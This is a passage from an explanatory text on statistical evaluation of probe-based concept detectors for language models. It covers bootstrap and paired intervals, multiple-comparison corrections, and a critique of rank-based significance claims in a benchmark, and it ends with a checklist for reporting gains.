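Goldberg and colleagues compute their intervals by bootstrapping over examples. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate F1. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In all six rows of the table, the interval for the maximum lies entirely above the interval for the best competing method. Even on OpenSurfaces, where the gain is smallest, the scores are 0.567 ± 0.015 and 0.514 ± 0.014. These gains are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test images or texts.

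Comparing separate confidence intervals is a stricter test than necessary when both detectors process the same examples. Suppose detectors A and B classify the same 500 texts, and A is right on 430 and B on 415. If these results came from separate sets of texts, the difference of 3 percentage points would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose both are right on 405 texts and both are wrong on 60. Then A alone is right on 25 texts and B alone on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.7% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

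This paired test works for accuracy, but for F1, researchers can resample the texts, score both detectors on the same sample, calculate the difference in F1, and repeat. The interval for that difference is usually narrower than one would expect from the detectors' separate intervals, because difficult texts tend to lower both scores.

A bootstrap over examples keeps the concepts fixed, so it doesn't show how the gain might vary with other concepts. The six gains give a rough idea of that variation. If we treat the six datasets as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 7 to 13 points for the average gain and about 2 to 19 points for the gain on a single new dataset. Both ranges are optimistic if the six datasets resemble one another more than they resemble the user's dataset.

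A bootstrap over test examples keeps the detectors fixed, so it doesn't measure variation from training. A different random seed or sample of training texts would produce a different vector, and researchers have to repeat the training to measure that variation. If a detector has a tuned threshold, each repetition should include the tuning, since the threshold varies with the validation data.

The more methods researchers compare, the more likely they are to get a significant result by luck. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. It also helps to choose the best setting on validation data and score it once on test data, but researchers who score 20 methods on the test set and report the winner still need the correction.

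Goldberg and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their main comparison because their own method is the same in every row. They choose the strongest competing method by its test score, which even gives the competing methods a slight advantage.

### A small gain that is significant by ranks

*PoolBench* shows how a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The winning strategy has an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. If each ranked 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative passage, the winner would get 16 more pairs right. The lead is 0.003 on Llama, 0.019 on Gemma and 0.025 on Mistral.

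Before running the main experiments, Agarwal set a minimum detectable effect of 0.05, the smallest true difference the study was designed to detect reliably. The lead of 0.016 is less than a third of that. The 0.05 applies to single concepts, though, and an average over 17 concepts is more precise, so Agarwal treats differences between averages as reliably different from zero when they are above about 0.015. The lead exceeds this limit by only 0.001, although Agarwal claims that all the main comparisons exceed it by a wide margin.

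The claim of significance comes from ranks. For each concept and model, Agarwal ranks the 19 strategies from best to worst and then averages each strategy's ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs of strategies and calls a difference significant if it exceeds a critical distance,

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

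where $k$ is the number of strategies, $N$ is the number of independent rankings, and $q$ is about 3.5 for 19 strategies at the 5% level. This accounts for there being 171 possible pairs, about nine of which would look significant by chance without a correction.

The winner's average rank is 4.70 and the last token's is 13.12. The difference of 8.42 is slightly more than the critical distance of 8.07. But according to the paper, the test uses 11 concepts, while the formula uses an "effective" $N$ of 12.1. With $N = 11$, the critical distance would be about 8.45, and the difference would no longer be significant.

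The paper also quotes a p-value of $2\times10^{-36}$ beside this comparison, but it comes from a Friedman test of whether any of the 19 strategies differ. Some clearly do, since the first token scores at chance, so the p-value doesn't show that the winner differs from the last token.

Ranks ignore the size of a difference. If one strategy beat another by 0.001 in F1 on each of 11 independent concepts, a simple test of which one won more often would give a p-value of 0.001. That would be good evidence of a consistent lead, but the lead would be too small to justify changing a detector.

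The choice of concepts makes the ranks harder to interpret. The test leaves out six concepts for which a small neural network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03. Four of them (toxicity, deference, frustration and film reviews) are among the six concepts of medium difficulty, where the choice of strategy matters most. Of the 11 concepts that remain, six are so easy that most strategies score above 0.90. Another three (causation, contrast and hedging) have scores of about 0.4, which were already doubtful.

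Those three concepts probably explain why the first token, with an AUROC of 0.502, has a slightly better average rank (13.00) than the last token (13.12). When most strategies score about 0.4, a useless strategy that scores 0.5 ranks near the top. The first token is a constant start marker, so an average rank that can't separate it from the last token is weak evidence that the last token is a poor choice.

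The difference between the best and worst extraction techniques, 0.147, is much more convincing. It is nearly three times the minimum detectable effect and similar in all three models, at 0.148, 0.154 and 0.137. Out of 1,000 pairs, the best technique would correctly order 147 more pairs than the worst. A user can safely conclude that the worst technique, a version of linear artificial tomography, is a bad choice for this task. Difference in means beats logistic regression by only 0.006, which is too small a gap to justify choosing one over the other.

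### What a report of a gain should state

1. The base rate in the test data, and the F1 of always saying yes.
2. Precision and recall for both methods, and the data used to set each threshold.
3. The strongest rival, and whether it received the same tuning.
4. The weights used to average over concepts, with the result for each concept.
5. The average gain and the smallest one, as well as the largest.
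6. A paired interval for the difference, and whether it covers new examples, new concepts and new training runs.
7. The number of methods and settings compared, and the data used to choose among them.
8. The number of errors prevented per 1,000 inputs at the base rate expected in use.
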